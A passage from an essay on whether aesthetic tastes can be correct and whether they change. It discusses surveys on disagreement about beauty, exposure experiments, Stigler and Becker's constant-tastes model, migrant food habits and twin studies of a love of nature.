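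The comparison with rain also suggests what is wrong with relativism. Someone who says at noon that it is raining doesn't disagree with someone who says at midnight that it isn't. If Ruth is right by her taste and Daniel is right by his, perhaps they don't disagree either. MacFarlane can reply that they do disagree, because nobody judging by a single taste could count them both as right. But then Ruth, judging by her own taste, must count Daniel's denial as false. She can add that he judged sensibly given his taste, but "faultless" seemed to mean more than that.

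On J. L. Mackie's view, Ruth means something stronger and is wrong. In *Ethics* (1977) he argued that people who make moral judgments claim that there are values independent of anyone's attitudes, and that no such values exist. He thought the same about beauty. On this error theory, Ruth credits the valley with a quality that calls for everyone's admiration, and no valley has one. She and Daniel therefore contradict each other. Daniel is right to deny that the valley is beautiful, as he would be about any other valley, but he would be wrong to call it ugly.

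Mackie's theory depends on a claim about what ordinary people mean. If most people who call valleys beautiful never intended to speak for everyone, they have not made the error he attributes to them.

### What people say when someone disagrees

Hume and Kant had made much the same assumption as Mackie about ordinary opinion. Cova, Olivola and colleagues (2019), in *De Pulchritudine non est Disputandum?*, tested it on 2,392 people from 25 populations in 19 countries across the Americas, Europe and Asia. Each person described something they found very beautiful, such as a natural object or a work of art. They then imagined meeting someone who said he did not find it beautiful at all, and chose one of three descriptions of the situation. Only 7% said that one person was correct and the other was not, and they were the least sure of their answer. Another 41% said that both were correct, and 52%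 said that neither was, because it made no sense to talk about correctness in this case.

The share who thought only one party was correct ran from 4.8% in Europe to 22% in South and Southeast Asia, where the respondents came from India and Indonesia. This was the least popular answer in every region, but the regions differed more over the other two. In East Asia 54% said that both parties were correct, while in South America 69% said that neither was. "Both" fits people who are reporting what they like or who think that truth is relative to a taste, and "neither" is closer to Ayer's view. So most respondents rejected a common standard of beauty, but they didn't agree on an alternative.

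Cova and colleagues also checked whether people who were more educated, or more inclined to question their first intuitions, were more likely to agree with the philosophers' assumption. Both groups were less likely to say that one party was correct. People who had chosen to specialise in philosophy were more likely to say so, but only 17% did.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Experimental Philosophy of Art and Aesthetics* (2024), Zangwill objected that the question was about who was right, when it should have been about who had said something true. Someone who makes a lucky guess that it is raining says something true, but on his view they aren't *right*, because being right requires a justification. A respondent might therefore think that one party had said something true and still refuse to call either of them correct. The wording was also weak because the imagined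 stranger said only that he did not *find* the thing beautiful, which doesn't contradict someone who says that it is.

To test whether the wording explained the original result, Cova and colleagues randomly divided 214 people in the United States into two groups. One group imagined seeing a distant tower and saying "I think that this tower is round", and someone nearby replying that he did not think it was round at all. The other group imagined praising a painting in a museum and hearing a similar reply about its beauty. Everyone answered one question about who was correct and another about who had said something true. If the wording were responsible, people should have been just as reluctant to say that one party was wrong about the tower as about the painting, but they were far less reluctant. Another 103 people considered a blunter exchange, in which one person says that the painting is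 beautiful and the other flatly denies it.

Cova asked the question about truth again in a separate study, which compared disagreements about beauty with a disagreement about whether something was made of steel. The table shows how many people in each study thought that exactly one party was correct or had said something true.

| Study | Question | Beauty | Plain fact |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,392 people in 19 countries | Is one correct? | 7% | not asked |
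| 214 people in the United States | Is one correct? | 13% | 70% (tower) |
| The same 214 people | Did one say something true? | 12% | 65% (tower) |
| 103 people, blunter exchange | Is one correct? | 23% | not asked |
| The same 103 people | Did one say something true? | 24% | not asked |
| Cova's separate study | Did one say something true? | 40% | 71% (steel) |

The 7% figure clearly depends on how the question is worded. In Cova's separate study, 40% gave that answer, making it the most common, just ahead of the 39% who thought that both parties had said something true. But wherever researchers asked about both kinds of disagreement, people treated disagreements about beauty very differently from those about shape or steel. This is a problem for Mackie in particular, because his theory requires most speakers to claim a universal correctness that most of these respondents rejected.

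Realists, who believe that things are beautiful or ugly whatever anyone feels, can reply that their claim was about what people do. They never denied that people *say* there is no accounting for taste, as Filippo Contesi and colleagues point out in a 2024 criticism described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. Someone who ticks "neither is correct" may still insist that a friend is wrong about a film. Zangwill likewise compares survey respondents to people who take part in a ritual but can't describe it.

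A questionnaire mostly collects people's theories, but arguing about a film doesn't prove that people secretly believe in correct answers either. Cova and colleagues suggest that they may be trying to change each other's attitudes, or to get each other to notice something, which is how Ayer described what critics do.

Other experiments place ordinary opinion between the two camps. Andow (2022) found that people seem to think judgments of beauty can be correct or incorrect, though perhaps only relative to the circumstances in which someone makes them. In Cova's experiment, people were less willing to call a man's judgment true if he found the Eiffel Tower beautiful because he was high on drugs than if he was sober. Hume similarly said that a man with a fever does not trust his palate. A subjectivist can also accept that the drugged man's judgment is faulty, as long as the reason is that the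 drug gave him a response that isn't really his.

Philosophers are more evenly divided than the public appears to be. In the latest poll by PhilPapers, an online philosophy index, 43.5% of 1,700 philosophers accepted or leaned towards the view that aesthetic value is objective, and 40.6% towards the view that it is subjective (*Survey Results*, 2020). The 2020 poll covered a wider group than the first one, in 2009, so the totals aren't comparable, but among similar departments the subjective view overtook the objective one between the two polls. Cova and colleagues found that in 2009 only 26% of specialists in aesthetics chose "subjective", compared with 46% of other respondents. Studying beauty may reveal that it is objective, or people who already believe so may be more inclined to study it.

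### Where likings come from

A subjectivist can leave open why Ruth likes the valley and Daniel doesn't. The sociologist Pierre Bourdieu thought social class largely explained such differences. His *Distinction* (1979) draws on a survey of 1,217 people in France about music, furniture, food and much else. University teachers tended to choose Bach's *Well-Tempered Clavier*, and manual workers *The Blue Danube*. Asked what would make a beautiful photograph, people with little schooling favoured a sunset over the sea, while highly educated people were more likely to say that cabbages or the bark of a tree could make one. Bourdieu concluded that upbringing and schooling give people the tastes of their class, and that these tastes then mark them as belonging to it. On this account, what Hume called delicacy looks a lot like a display of good education.

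How people feel about their own pleasures offers some support for this. Kris Goffin and Florian Cova studied guilty pleasures and found that people's guilt depended on what enjoying the work might reveal about their morals or intelligence, not on whether they thought the work was bad.

*Changing Highbrow Taste* (1996), by Richard Peterson and Roger Kern, challenged the simple picture of highbrow and lowbrow taste. It compared American surveys from 1982 and 1992 and found that lovers of classical music and opera had come to like more kinds of popular music as well. Liking opera no longer went with disliking country music, if it ever had. Bourdieu's defenders can reply that broad taste is now the mark of status, and they may be right. But if both narrow and broad taste count as marks of high status, it is hard to say what evidence could refute his theory.

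Like class, what a person happens to see often might shape their taste. People tend to like things more after seeing them repeatedly, even if they don't remember seeing them. Psychologists call this the mere exposure effect. Cutting (2003) asked whether the effect helps keep famous paintings famous. He took 66 pictures connected with Gustave Caillebotte, the painter and collector who left his Impressionist collection to the French state, and paired each with a similar picture by the same artist. To estimate how often people might have come across each picture, he and an assistant searched Cornell University's libraries and counted 4,232 reproductions in 980 books.

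In Cutting's study, 166 Cornell students said which picture in each pair they liked better. They chose the one with more reproductions 59% of the time, although they recognised fewer than 3% of the pictures. Publishers may simply reproduce better pictures, so Cutting tried some of the pairs on children aged six to nine, who had seen little Impressionist art. They showed no preference for the more published picture, which he took as evidence for exposure. Hume's view could also explain the result. He thought that judging paintings takes practice and that beginners admire bright colours, which Cutting said the children seemed to like.

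His last experiment is harder to explain away. Over 21 lectures, he showed a different class the less published picture of each pair four times and the more published one once, for about two seconds each time and without comment. The students then chose the more published picture only 48% of the time, compared with 57% for the same pairs in the earlier class. The extra showings cancelled the famous pictures' advantage but did not produce a clear preference for the obscure ones. The paintings' quality had not changed during the term, so something else had affected the students' choices, although the experiment does not show that quality had no influence.

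This gives some experimental support to the worry that Hume's test of time partly measures what publishers and schools put in front of people. In *Mere Exposure to Bad Art*, Meskin, Phelan and colleagues (2013) tried to defend the test by studying how exposure affects people's liking for bad paintings. They repeatedly showed people landscapes by the Victorian painter John Everett Millais and by Thomas Kinkade, who is known for his paintings of glowing cottages. People liked the Kinkades less after seeing them more often, but this did not happen with the Millais paintings. A Humean can say that repeated looking gave people the practice they needed to notice what was wrong with the Kinkades.

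The result for Millais is weaker than some of the publicity implied. In the University of Leeds' statement on the experiment, *Does increased exposure to a piece of art make us like it more?*, one of the researchers says that people liked Millais more after exposure. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, this rise was not statistically significant. The experiment also used one painter to represent good art and one to represent bad, and the two differ in many other ways. Perhaps people tire of very sweet pictures as they tire of very sweet food.

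Choosing more bad painters raises a further problem. Meskin, Moore and colleagues (2013), in *How do you know if 'bad' art really is bad?*, describe considering the painter Armen Eloyan for follow-up studies. They came to like his pictures over time, so they dropped him, reasoning that if his work were bad they should have come to like it less. But if researchers drop every bad painter whose work they come to like more, they can't discover that exposure sometimes makes people like bad art.

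Together, the experiments weaken Hume's test but leave it usable. Popularity over centuries is partly a product of exposure, so it proves less than he thought. But exposure doesn't make people like just anything, so it probably isn't the whole explanation. A subjectivist can accept both results. If most people tire of Kinkade's paintings after repeated viewing, the subjectivist can say that this is only a fact about most people's responses, and that someone who loves the paintings more each year isn't mistaken.

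The philosopher Bence Nanay points out that in these experiments, exposure to a painting changed people's liking for that painting, but nobody has shown that it changed their liking for others in the same style. A taste is for a kind of thing, so Cutting's students may have ended the term with some new favourites but the same taste in painting.

### Neither correct nor unimportant

If subjectivism is true, Ruth's love of forests is neither correct nor incorrect. It doesn't follow that her love can't be very strong, that it can't be about anything beyond her own pleasure, or that she might as well swap it for another. Daniel tells her that all three follow, but each conclusion needs an extra premise that is false.

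People can be strongly attached to something without thinking that everyone ought to value it. A widower may grieve for years without thinking that strangers are wrong not to grieve. Cova and colleagues asked people about things they found *very* beautiful, and nearly all declined to say that someone who disagreed was mistaken. We can't infer from their answers how much they would mind losing those things. A woman can say "neither of us is correct" about the beauty of the beach where she learned to swim, and still be heartbroken when a developer builds on it.

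Daniel's next conclusion confuses the person who has a liking with the thing that person likes. The liking is Ruth's, but its object is the forest. Korsgaard's distinction allows her to value the forest as an end even if its worth depends on creatures like her. Bourdieu's account also allows people to value things as ends. Parents' love for their children helps pass on the parents' genes, but parents don't love their children in order to pass on genes. Similarly, a taste for Bach may mark a man's class even if he listens only for the music. If he would give up Bach once people of a lower class started listening, then the music was a means to something else. Subjectivism doesn't settle whether he would, because that depends on the man.

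Daniel's last conclusion, that the taste is freely revisable, doesn't follow either. A response can be subjective without being under anyone's control, as nobody can decide to enjoy the taste of soap. An objection to losing a taste also doesn't have to depend on the taste being correct. If Ruth wished unconditionally for the forests to stand, that would give her a reason to object.

Even on a subjectivist view, Ruth can say that forests would still be beautiful if she stopped enjoying them. She could be judging that future by the taste she has now, as MacFarlane's relativist would say, or expressing her present admiration for forests that her future self would ignore, as Blackburn's expressivist would say.

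If subjectivism is true, she can't say that without her love of forests she would be blind to a beauty that is there for everyone. But people who want to improve her also can't tell her that her taste is defective and that she ought to acquire a better one.

If subjectivism is true, it applies equally to the man with the sugared tea and the cellist, so it can't explain why only one of them would mind losing a taste.

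## Do tastes change, or only the cost of enjoying things?

The cellist takes care to keep her love of quartets because she thinks she could lose it. Stigler and Becker (1977), in *De Gustibus Non Est Disputandum*, proposed that economists treat tastes as constant over time and much the same from one person to the next. On this view, if the cellist stopped listening for a few years, her taste would stay the same, but she would lose some of her skill as a listener, and quartets would take more effort to enjoy.

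The title of Stigler and Becker's paper is a Latin proverb meaning that there is no disputing about tastes. People usually take it to mean that an argument should stop once two people find that they simply like different things. Stigler and Becker instead wrote that nobody argues about tastes for the same reason that nobody argues about the Rocky Mountains: both will still be there next year and are "the same to all men".

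### A working assumption

Stigler and Becker admitted that their thesis "does not permit of direct proof" and that anyone could quickly list things it had not yet explained, such as inflation. They defended it as the more productive way to do economics. Suppose that ticket sales at an opera house double. If an economist says this happened because people have come to like opera, the inquiry ends and the problem passes to psychologists. An economist who assumes that tastes have not changed must keep looking for a change in prices or incomes, and can then check whether that change had its other expected effects.

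Stigler and Becker wanted economists to choose between the two approaches by their results. They thought the results already favoured their own approach, because assuming that tastes differ had never helped explain any significant behaviour. But an assumption can be useful without being true, as a navigator can plot a good course by treating the Earth as a perfect sphere. So even if they were right about method, Ruth could not conclude that her own tastes had never changed.

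The obvious objection to Stigler and Becker's claim that tastes are stable is that people grow to love some things. The economist Alfred Marshall had remarked that the more good music a man hears, the stronger his taste for it is likely to become. Stigler and Becker set out to explain this without assuming that the taste itself changes.

### How listening makes music cheaper

Stigler and Becker relied on a newer economic theory, in which a household combines the goods it buys with its own time and skill to produce the things it really wants, which economists call "commodities". In older theory, the household enjoys the goods directly. Music appreciation is a commodity in the newer sense, because a listener has to produce it from recordings, time and a trained ear.

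The model has three parts. The listener's satisfaction is

*U* = *U*(*M*, *Z*),

where *M* is the amount of music appreciation she produces and *Z* stands for all the other commodities. This function never changes, which is what it means in the model for her tastes to be constant. She produces appreciation according to

*M* = *M*(*t*, *S*),

where *t* is the time she gives to music and *S* is her music capital. Capital of this kind, which Stigler and Becker called consumption capital, is the skill and experience that a person has built up through past consumption and that makes later enjoyment cheaper to produce. Finally, her capital in any period *j* depends on how much music she has appreciated before and on her education, *E*:

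*S*ⱼ = *h*(*M*ⱼ₋₁, *M*ⱼ₋₂, …, *E*ⱼ).

Education probably makes each hour of past listening add more to a person's enjoyment of music. Stigler and Becker used this to explain why educated people consume more "good" music, which they defined as music that educated people like.

Although music appreciation has no market price, it has a shadow price, which is what it costs the listener to produce one more unit. In the simplest case, appreciation equals time multiplied by skill. If an hour of the listener's time is worth 20 dollars and her skill is 1, a unit of appreciation takes an hour and costs her 20 dollars. If years of listening raise her skill to 2, a unit takes half an hour and costs 10 dollars. She will then want more of it, as people generally do when a price halves, and her friends will mistake this for a new love of music.

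Whether she spends more time listening depends on the elasticity of her demand, which measures how strongly the amount she wants responds to the price. If the elasticity is a constant *ε*, halving the price multiplies the amount she wants by 2 to the power *ε*. Each unit now takes half as long, so her listening time is multiplied by half that factor. Suppose she began with four hours a week, which gave her four units.

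| Elasticity of demand | Appreciation per week at skill 2 | Listening time per week at skill 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 5.7 units | 2.8 hours |
| 1 | 8 units | 4 hours |
| 2 | 16 units | 8 hours |

She gets more out of music than before in every row, but she listens longer only if the elasticity is above 1. With an elasticity of 0.5, someone who judged her love of music by how long she listened would think it had faded.

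The example omits one term. Listening today also adds to the skill that she will use later, so part of each hour is an investment. In the full model the shadow price is

*π* = *w*/*MP* − *A*,

where *w* is the value of an hour, *MP* is the extra appreciation that one more hour would produce, and *A* is the value of the future time that a unit of appreciation today will save. If that saving were worth 3 dollars, the beginner's price would be 17 dollars and not 20. A young listener has decades in which to use her skill, so *A* is large for her. It falls towards zero at the end of life. Stigler and Becker concluded that people have a reason to put extra time into music while they are young, and that in old age they may let their skill run down because there is little time left to use it.

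### Heroin and Mozart

Stigler and Becker called people addicted to something if they put more time or goods into it the more they had already consumed. By that definition, a person can be addicted to tennis. They called an addiction beneficial if past consumption adds to a person's capital, and harmful if it uses that capital up. They did not use "harmful" to mean that the addict was unwise or hurt anyone else.

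In their account, a heroin user produces euphoria, and each dose leaves him less able to produce it next time. Suppose he once got four units of euphoria a week from four doses, and his capacity has since halved. Each unit now takes two doses instead of one, which doubles its price. If his elasticity of demand is 0.5, he will want only 2.8 units but need 5.7 doses to get them, so he will take more heroin and enjoy it less. If his elasticity were 2, he would want only one unit and cut down to two doses.

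So in this model, the time a person spends on music keeps growing only when demand for it is elastic, and heroin use grows only when demand for euphoria is inelastic. Stigler and Becker thought this reversed the usual explanation of addiction, which is that addicts will pay almost anything because they are addicted. In the model, the addict's use grows because he already wanted euphoria at almost any price.

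Becker and Kevin Murphy developed the idea in 1988 into a theory of rational addiction, in which people foresee how today's consumption will affect them later. It implies that a permanent rise in price will reduce consumption more than a temporary one, and that people with a strong addiction will quit abruptly, if they quit at all. The theory is harder to reconcile with the many addicts who struggle to stop and then relapse, knowing they will regret it.

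### What a walker learns

Ruth's brother Daniel, who saw nothing beautiful in the valley, takes a course in birdsong. In April the woods sound like noise to him. By June he can pick out a wren, a blackcap and a treecreeper, and he stays out until dusk. In Stigler and Becker's model, he has acquired capital, in this case skill at recognizing birdsong, rather than what most people would call a taste for woods. On this account, he always wanted what Ruth wants, and an hour in a wood now gives him more of it. Their earlier disagreement about the valley would then reflect a difference in skill rather than taste.

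For Hume, practice made someone a better judge, whereas in the economists' model it makes him a more efficient consumer.

There are other ways to describe Daniel's progress. Arielli (2024), in *A Taste for Habits*, gives the example of someone who has learned to follow nineteenth-century Russian novels. With practice they take him less effort, and he comes to enjoy more demanding books. Stigler and Becker could have used the same example, but Arielli treats it as a case of habit forming a preference. *Preference Discovery*, a 2018 economics paper, offers another description, using the example of a co-author who had always assumed she would dislike celeriac. When she finally tried some, she liked it, so she had been wrong about her own taste. Perhaps Daniel would also have liked birdsong all along but had never listened to it.

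How quickly the enjoyment came helps to separate some of these descriptions. One mouthful was enough to enjoy the celeriac, which is too little time to build up any skill. If Daniel's pleasure grew week by week as he learned more songs, he was doing more than discovering an old preference. But his pleasure would also grow slowly if his taste were gradually changing, so slow growth does not show that Arielli is wrong.

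### The forest as an ingredient

*U*(*M*, *Z*) includes only what people make out of quartets and forests, not the quartets and forests themselves. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates this idea with building materials. Whether someone prefers a batch of wood or a crate of bricks depends on whether she wants to make a fire, a shelter or a sculpture, because she cares about the result. If Ruth's forests are like the wood, they have only instrumental value for her, and she should accept anything that gives the same result for less. The planning scholar Martin Krieger had already suggested in 1973 that people could learn to accept substitutes for nature.

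Under the model, the cellist would mind losing her taste because she has spent years learning to appreciate quartets, while the man with the sugared tea would not mind losing his because nobody needs training to enjoy sugar. But by that reasoning, she should accept an equally good replacement. Suppose someone offers to instantly replace her ear for quartets with an equally good ear for jazz, and assures her that she will get just as much appreciation from it. If she only wants to appreciate music in general, she has no reason to refuse, so if she does refuse, she must want the quartets themselves.

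The conclusion that forests are only instruments also depends on how one describes the commodity. If Ruth produces calm in the woods, a hot bath might do instead. If she produces appreciation of wild forest, only a wild forest will do, just as nobody can produce music appreciation without music. Stigler and Becker gave no rule for how narrowly to describe a commodity. They didn't need one to predict how long people listen to music, but Ruth needs one before she can use the model to learn whether anything could replace her forests.

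Her donations to protect the forest in Karelia are even harder to fit into the model, since she puts in no time or skill and gets no walk. An economist might say that she is buying the comforting belief that the forest still stands. Stigler and Becker treated advertising similarly, arguing that an advertisement leads people to think, rightly or wrongly, that a product will give them more of what they want, which works like a cut in its price. But if Ruth wanted only comfort, a convincing lie about Karelia would serve her as well as the trees. If her preference is object-directed, the lie would not serve her as well, and the economist would have to add the forest itself to *U* alongside *M* and *Z*. The mathematics allows this, but Ruth's love of the forest would then no longer be instrumental, even though her tastes were still constant.

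### Is any change of taste left?

In a Mises Daily article that borrows the economists' title, *De Gustibus Non Est Disputandum*, Gene Callahan accused them of defining changes in taste out of existence by calling every such change a change in consumption capital. A man who liked chocolate ice cream last year and likes vanilla now does not seem to have calculated that vanilla gives him a better return on his skills. Some economists avoid explaining things by tastes because nobody can observe a taste, but Callahan replied that nobody can observe consumption capital either. He also asked why, if everyone has the same tastes, heroin users do not take up music, which rewards practice. If heroin is still the better choice, it is odd that music lovers do not take it.

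Different shadow prices can partly explain why people with identical tastes enjoy different things. A girl who grew up among musicians, for example, starts with capital for appreciating music that a heroin user may never have had. But Stigler and Becker conceded that they could not say why some people become addicted to alcohol and others to Mozart, and they invited explanations from any discipline.

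They could also reply that a definition is harmless if the theory built on it makes predictions. For example, they predicted that when a country's way of life changes, the young will change their habits more than the old, even if the tastes of the old are no more fixed. Older people have skills suited to the old ways and fewer years to benefit from learning new ones. The prediction is sensible, but anyone who thinks that tastes harden with age would make it too.

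The model would be easier to test if researchers could measure capital separately from enjoyment. If Daniel got full marks in a birdsong exam and still found the woods dull, that would look like a difference in taste, but an economist could reply that he lacked some other kind of capital. An economist could also fit the experiments on exposure to paintings to the model. Cutting's students hardly looked long enough to learn a skill, but familiarity could count as a form of capital. When people liked Kinkade's cottages less after seeing them more often, an economist could say that looking had used up their capital, as heroin does. Because the model can explain either result afterwards, it doesn't predict which will occur.

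*De gustibus est disputandum* (Emmett 2006), whose title drops the "not" from the proverb, is a reply to Stigler and Becker in the style of Frank Knight, the Chicago economist who had taught Stigler and who died five years before their article came out. Knight had argued in 1922 that people chiefly want better wants, more than they want to satisfy the ones they have. A concert-goer who wishes she liked Schoenberg wants this kind of change. Stigler and Becker could say that she wishes for more music capital, but she may already be able to follow every bar and wish only that she cared, and their model can't represent that wish. Albert Hirschman made a related complaint, that the model leaves out people who change their preferences by reflecting on them, and other economists have since built models in which people choose what to prefer.

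A different objection draws on the idea that preferences are real mental states that cause people's choices. Strohmaier and Messerli hold this view in *Preference Change* (2023), whereas many economists have treated preferences as shorthand for the choices themselves. If preferences are mental states, anything that alters the brain might alter them directly. Heroin, brain damage and growing up all alter the brain, and pregnancy probably does too. Anyone who thinks tastes stay constant through these changes needs to explain why, which Stigler and Becker did not try to do.

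Strohmaier and Messerli also dispute the claim that no rival approach is as general. A model in which tastes can change is more general because it includes constant tastes as a special case. The remaining advantage of constant tastes is simplicity, but keeping tastes constant requires extra assumptions, so it is sometimes simpler to say that tastes changed. To explain heroin addiction, Stigler and Becker had to assume that people want euphoria and that their demand for it is inelastic. To explain why someone who wore shoulder pads in the 1980s would not wear them now, a follower of theirs has to assume a constant desire for social distinction, which people satisfy by guessing which novelties others will approve of.

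This is a good objection to the claim that tastes never change. It is a weaker objection to the advice that economists should look for a change in prices before concluding that tastes have changed, which Strohmaier and Messerli think is worth following.

### Three ways to change one's mind about a path

Everyone agrees that some preferences change. Suppose Ruth usually takes the northern path through a wood because she thinks it leads past the oldest trees. If she hears that a storm has felled them, she will take the southern path. Strohmaier and Messerli would call her preference for the northern path derived, because it rests on a belief and a more basic preference for old trees. They would call the preference for old trees fundamental if it rested on no further preference. Stigler and Becker's thesis concerns only fundamental preferences.

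Bradley (2008), in *Becker's thesis and three models of preference change*, examined how much one can explain while holding tastes fixed. To compare his models, suppose that Ruth values a walk among old trees at 10 and a walk among young ones at 4. She values the southern path, whose trees she knows well, at 6. She is 90% sure that the northern path has old trees, so its expected value is 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 4 = 9.4, and she goes north.

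In the model Bradley calls classical conditioning, only new information can change her preference. When she hears about the storm, her confidence drops to 10%. The northern path is now worth 0.1 × 10 + 0.9 × 4 = 4.6, so she goes south.

In Jeffrey conditioning, named after the philosopher Richard Jeffrey, the beliefs she uses to interpret the information can also change. She might come to trust her guidebook less without hearing anything new about the trees. If her confidence fell to 30%, the northern path would be worth 5.8, and she would again go south. In both models, an old tree is still worth 10 to her.

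Bradley's generalised conditioning also allows the value of 10 to change. Ruth might stop caring how old trees are, so that any walk on the northern path is worth 4. She would then go south even though her beliefs hadn't changed. Becker's thesis would hold if we never needed this last model to explain what people do.

A neighbour who saw Ruth turn south could not tell which of these things had happened. He could always suppose that some belief of hers had changed, but Bradley objected that such suppositions "may well be as ad hoc as the assumptions about taste changes" that they replace. Dietrich and List (2011) noted that standard models of rational choice leave no room for genuine changes of preference, and proposed one that does. In a later paper, which Strohmaier and Messerli discuss, they explained that one can always keep preferences fixed by describing the options in finer and finer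 detail and attributing every apparent change of preference to new information about those details. But Ruth would then need beliefs and preferences about an enormous number of finely described walks, and it is not plausible that anyone has so many.

Bradley's approach mainly shows how a person can keep the rest of her preferences consistent once some of them have changed. Ruth could use it to work out which path to take once she no longer cared about old trees, but it would not explain why she had stopped caring. In *Preference change and conservatism*, Grüne-Yanoff (2011) criticised the approach as unrealistic and said it left out an important way in which preferences change.

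### People who move and keep their tastes

Migrants come closer to a test. A family that moves to a new region faces the same prices as its neighbours but has a different past. If only present prices and incomes mattered, the family would soon buy what its neighbours buy.

Atkin (2016), in *The Caloric Costs of Culture*, studied families who had moved between Indian states. The main grain people eat in India varies sharply by region. People in Kerala ate 13 times as much rice as wheat, while people in Punjab ate 10 times as much wheat as rice, although the relative price was similar in both states. Atkin used national surveys from 1983 and 1987–88 that recorded which of 169 foods 240,040 households ate, how much they ate, and whether they had come from another state. Atkin compared the migrants, about 6% of the total, with non-migrants in the same village or city block who spent the same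 amount on food.

On average, migrants got 1.6% fewer calories for their money than their neighbours. The gap was 7.2% when husband and wife had both migrated and the usual foods of their home state were poor value in their new village. The median person in that group consumed 2,156 calories a day, and Atkin calculated that the figure would have been 2,317 if they had shared their neighbours' preferences. Even undernourished families in the same position gave up 5.3%. The quarter of migrants whose home foods were the best value locally got 2.1% more calories than their neighbours, so moving alone does not explain the gap.

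Atkin concluded that migrants got fewer calories because they preferred the food of their home states, not because they didn't know what was cheap locally or lacked the pots and recipes to cook it well. A local husband or wife should have solved those problems, but families with only one migrant still got fewer calories. Women usually bought and cooked the food, so the gap should also have been larger when only the wife had migrated, but it was larger when only the husband had. Among families whose home foods were poor value, the gap was 3.3% with a migrant husband and 1.9% with a migrant wife. Atkin concluded from this that husbands had more say in what the family ate.

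This rules out the most natural kinds of consumption capital, the cook's skill and the shopper's knowledge, but not capital that belongs to the eater. Stigler and Becker could say that a man who has eaten rice since childhood has become good at enjoying it, and so gets more pleasure from a rupee's worth of rice than from a rupee's worth of wheat. That is hard to refute, but it is also hard to say what he has learned to do when eating rice that he cannot do when eating wheat. Someone who holds that tastes change can say more simply that his childhood taught him to like rice.

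The gap also shrank with time. Among migrants who had arrived at least 20 years before the survey, the average gap had disappeared, although those whose home foods were poor value still got 1.7% fewer calories than their neighbours. This fits both accounts, since the migrants may slowly have come to like the local food or built up the capital to enjoy it.

Shoppers in the United States show a similar loyalty to brands. In *The Evolution of Brand Preferences*, Bronnenberg, Dube and Gentzkow (2012) combined records of the packaged goods people bought with information about where they had lived. This let them separate the effect of a shopper's past from that of what local shops now stocked. They found that brand preferences form through experience, last a long time and account for 40% of the geographic variation in brands' market shares.

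Consumption capital is a less plausible explanation here, since nobody needs special training to prefer one brand of ketchup to another. But Stigler and Becker also argued that because comparing products takes time, people often do best to keep buying what they bought before. The cheaper the product is relative to the trouble of comparing, the longer they should wait before comparing again. Packaged groceries are cheap, so their theory predicts long habits. This explanation would be more convincing if people readily switched after trying another brand and finding it just as good. The trouble of comparing could not explain why someone who had already tried another brand still wanted the old one.

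In Stigler and Becker's 1977 model, a person's past affects present choices through the capital it leaves behind. Both studies therefore count only against a cruder version of the thesis, in which present prices and incomes explain everything. The studies cannot settle whether the past has changed people's tastes or their skills, but for some practical purposes the difference hardly matters. During the Bengal famine of 1943, in which at least 1.5 million people died, the authorities sent wheat to people who were used to rice, and much of it spoiled in the stores for lack of demand. The commission that investigated the famine suggested serving other grains in school meals, because children are more flexible than adults about what they eat. That suggestion makes sense whether tastes form in childhood or children have just had less practice at enjoying rice.

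## How fixed are tastes, and the love of nature in particular?

The Indian migrants' preference for the food of their home states was slow to change but not permanent. A love of forests might be harder to change than a liking for rice, especially if it is inborn. Researchers have measured how fixed tastes are in several ways, and a taste that seems fixed by one measure may seem much less fixed by another. Geneticists ask why some people care more about nature than others do. Psychologists have asked whether people like the same landscapes as each other, whether they still like them months later, and whether a message, a drug or an electrode can change what they like.

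### What twins can show

Chang, Cox and colleagues surveyed 1,153 pairs of British twins for *People's desire to be in nature and how they experience it* (2022). On a scale from 1 to 5, each twin rated six statements about how familiar and comfortable they were with the natural world and how much they wanted to be in it. The researchers called the average score "nature orientation". Identical twins had more similar scores than non-identical twins.

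Comparing the two kinds of twins lets researchers divide the differences between people into three parts, which add up to 1. *A* comes from differences in genes. *C* comes from surroundings that both twins shared, such as their childhood home. *E* is everything else, including errors of measurement. Identical twins have the same genes, while non-identical twins share on average half of the genes that vary between people. If both kinds of twins grow up in equally similar surroundings, their scores should correlate as follows:

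*r*(identical) = *A* + *C*

*r*(non-identical) = ½*A* + *C*

Subtracting the second line from the first and doubling the result gives *A*, the heritability. For example, correlations of 0.46 and 0.23 would give a heritability of 2 × (0.46 − 0.23) = 0.46 and leave nothing for *C*. Chang and colleagues fitted a more elaborate version of this model and estimated the heritability of nature orientation at 46%, with a margin of error from 26% to 67%. They found that shared surroundings made a negligible difference and that more than half of the variation fell under *E*.

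Heritability describes the differences between people in one population at one time, so the figure does not mean that genes supplied 46% of Ruth's love of forests and her walks supplied the rest. If every British school began taking its pupils to the woods each week, and they all came to love woods more, their upbringings would differ less. The heritability of nature orientation would then probably rise, even though experience had changed every pupil's taste. Chang and colleagues make a similar point about school results, which are highly heritable where schooling is adequate, even though children still have to learn everything they know.

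More surprisingly, a shared childhood home seemed to matter little. The twins were 60 on average, and Chang and colleagues suggest that parents may have a strong influence on children that fades after they leave home. Shared surroundings explained 39% of the variation in how built-up the twins' home districts were, while genes explained almost none. So a person may inherit a liking for nature without living near it.

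The 46% is best treated as a rough figure. Women made up 89% of the twins, and the questionnaire measured familiarity as well as desire. Identical twins may also agree more than other twins about what counts as "nature", which would make them look more alike in how much they want it. *Breaking the intergenerational cycle of extinction of experience*, a review of people's declining contact with nature, calls the genetic evidence limited and adds that eyesight, hearing and physical fitness are partly heritable too. Someone with sharp hearing gets more out of a wood full of birds, so some of the genes behind a love of nature may affect people's senses or fitness rather than their tastes.

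### Was the love of nature born on the savanna?

In 1984 the biologist Edward O. Wilson proposed that humans have an inborn tendency, which he called biophilia, to seek contact with other living things. The ecologist Gordon Orians developed a more specific idea, the savanna hypothesis. He proposed that human ancestors lived in African grassland with scattered trees, and that those who were drawn to such places found more food and safety. If the hypothesis is right, their descendants should still like the look of open country with a few trees and some water.

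Twin studies can't test either idea, because they explain differences between people, whereas Wilson and Orians were writing about what people have in common. Genes give nearly everyone two legs, yet the heritability of the number of legs is close to zero, since most exceptions come from accidents. A heritability of 46% for nature orientation therefore doesn't show that biophilia is true, and biophilia could be true even if that figure were zero.

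In a more direct test in 1982, John Balling and John Falk showed Americans of different ages photographs of several kinds of landscape, including savanna, forest and desert. Eight-year-olds liked savanna best, although they had presumably never been to one. Older people liked familiar kinds of forest just as much as savanna. Balling and Falk took this as a sign of an inborn preference that experience later modifies. But American children know parks and large lawns, which look a lot like savanna, so they may have learned the preference.

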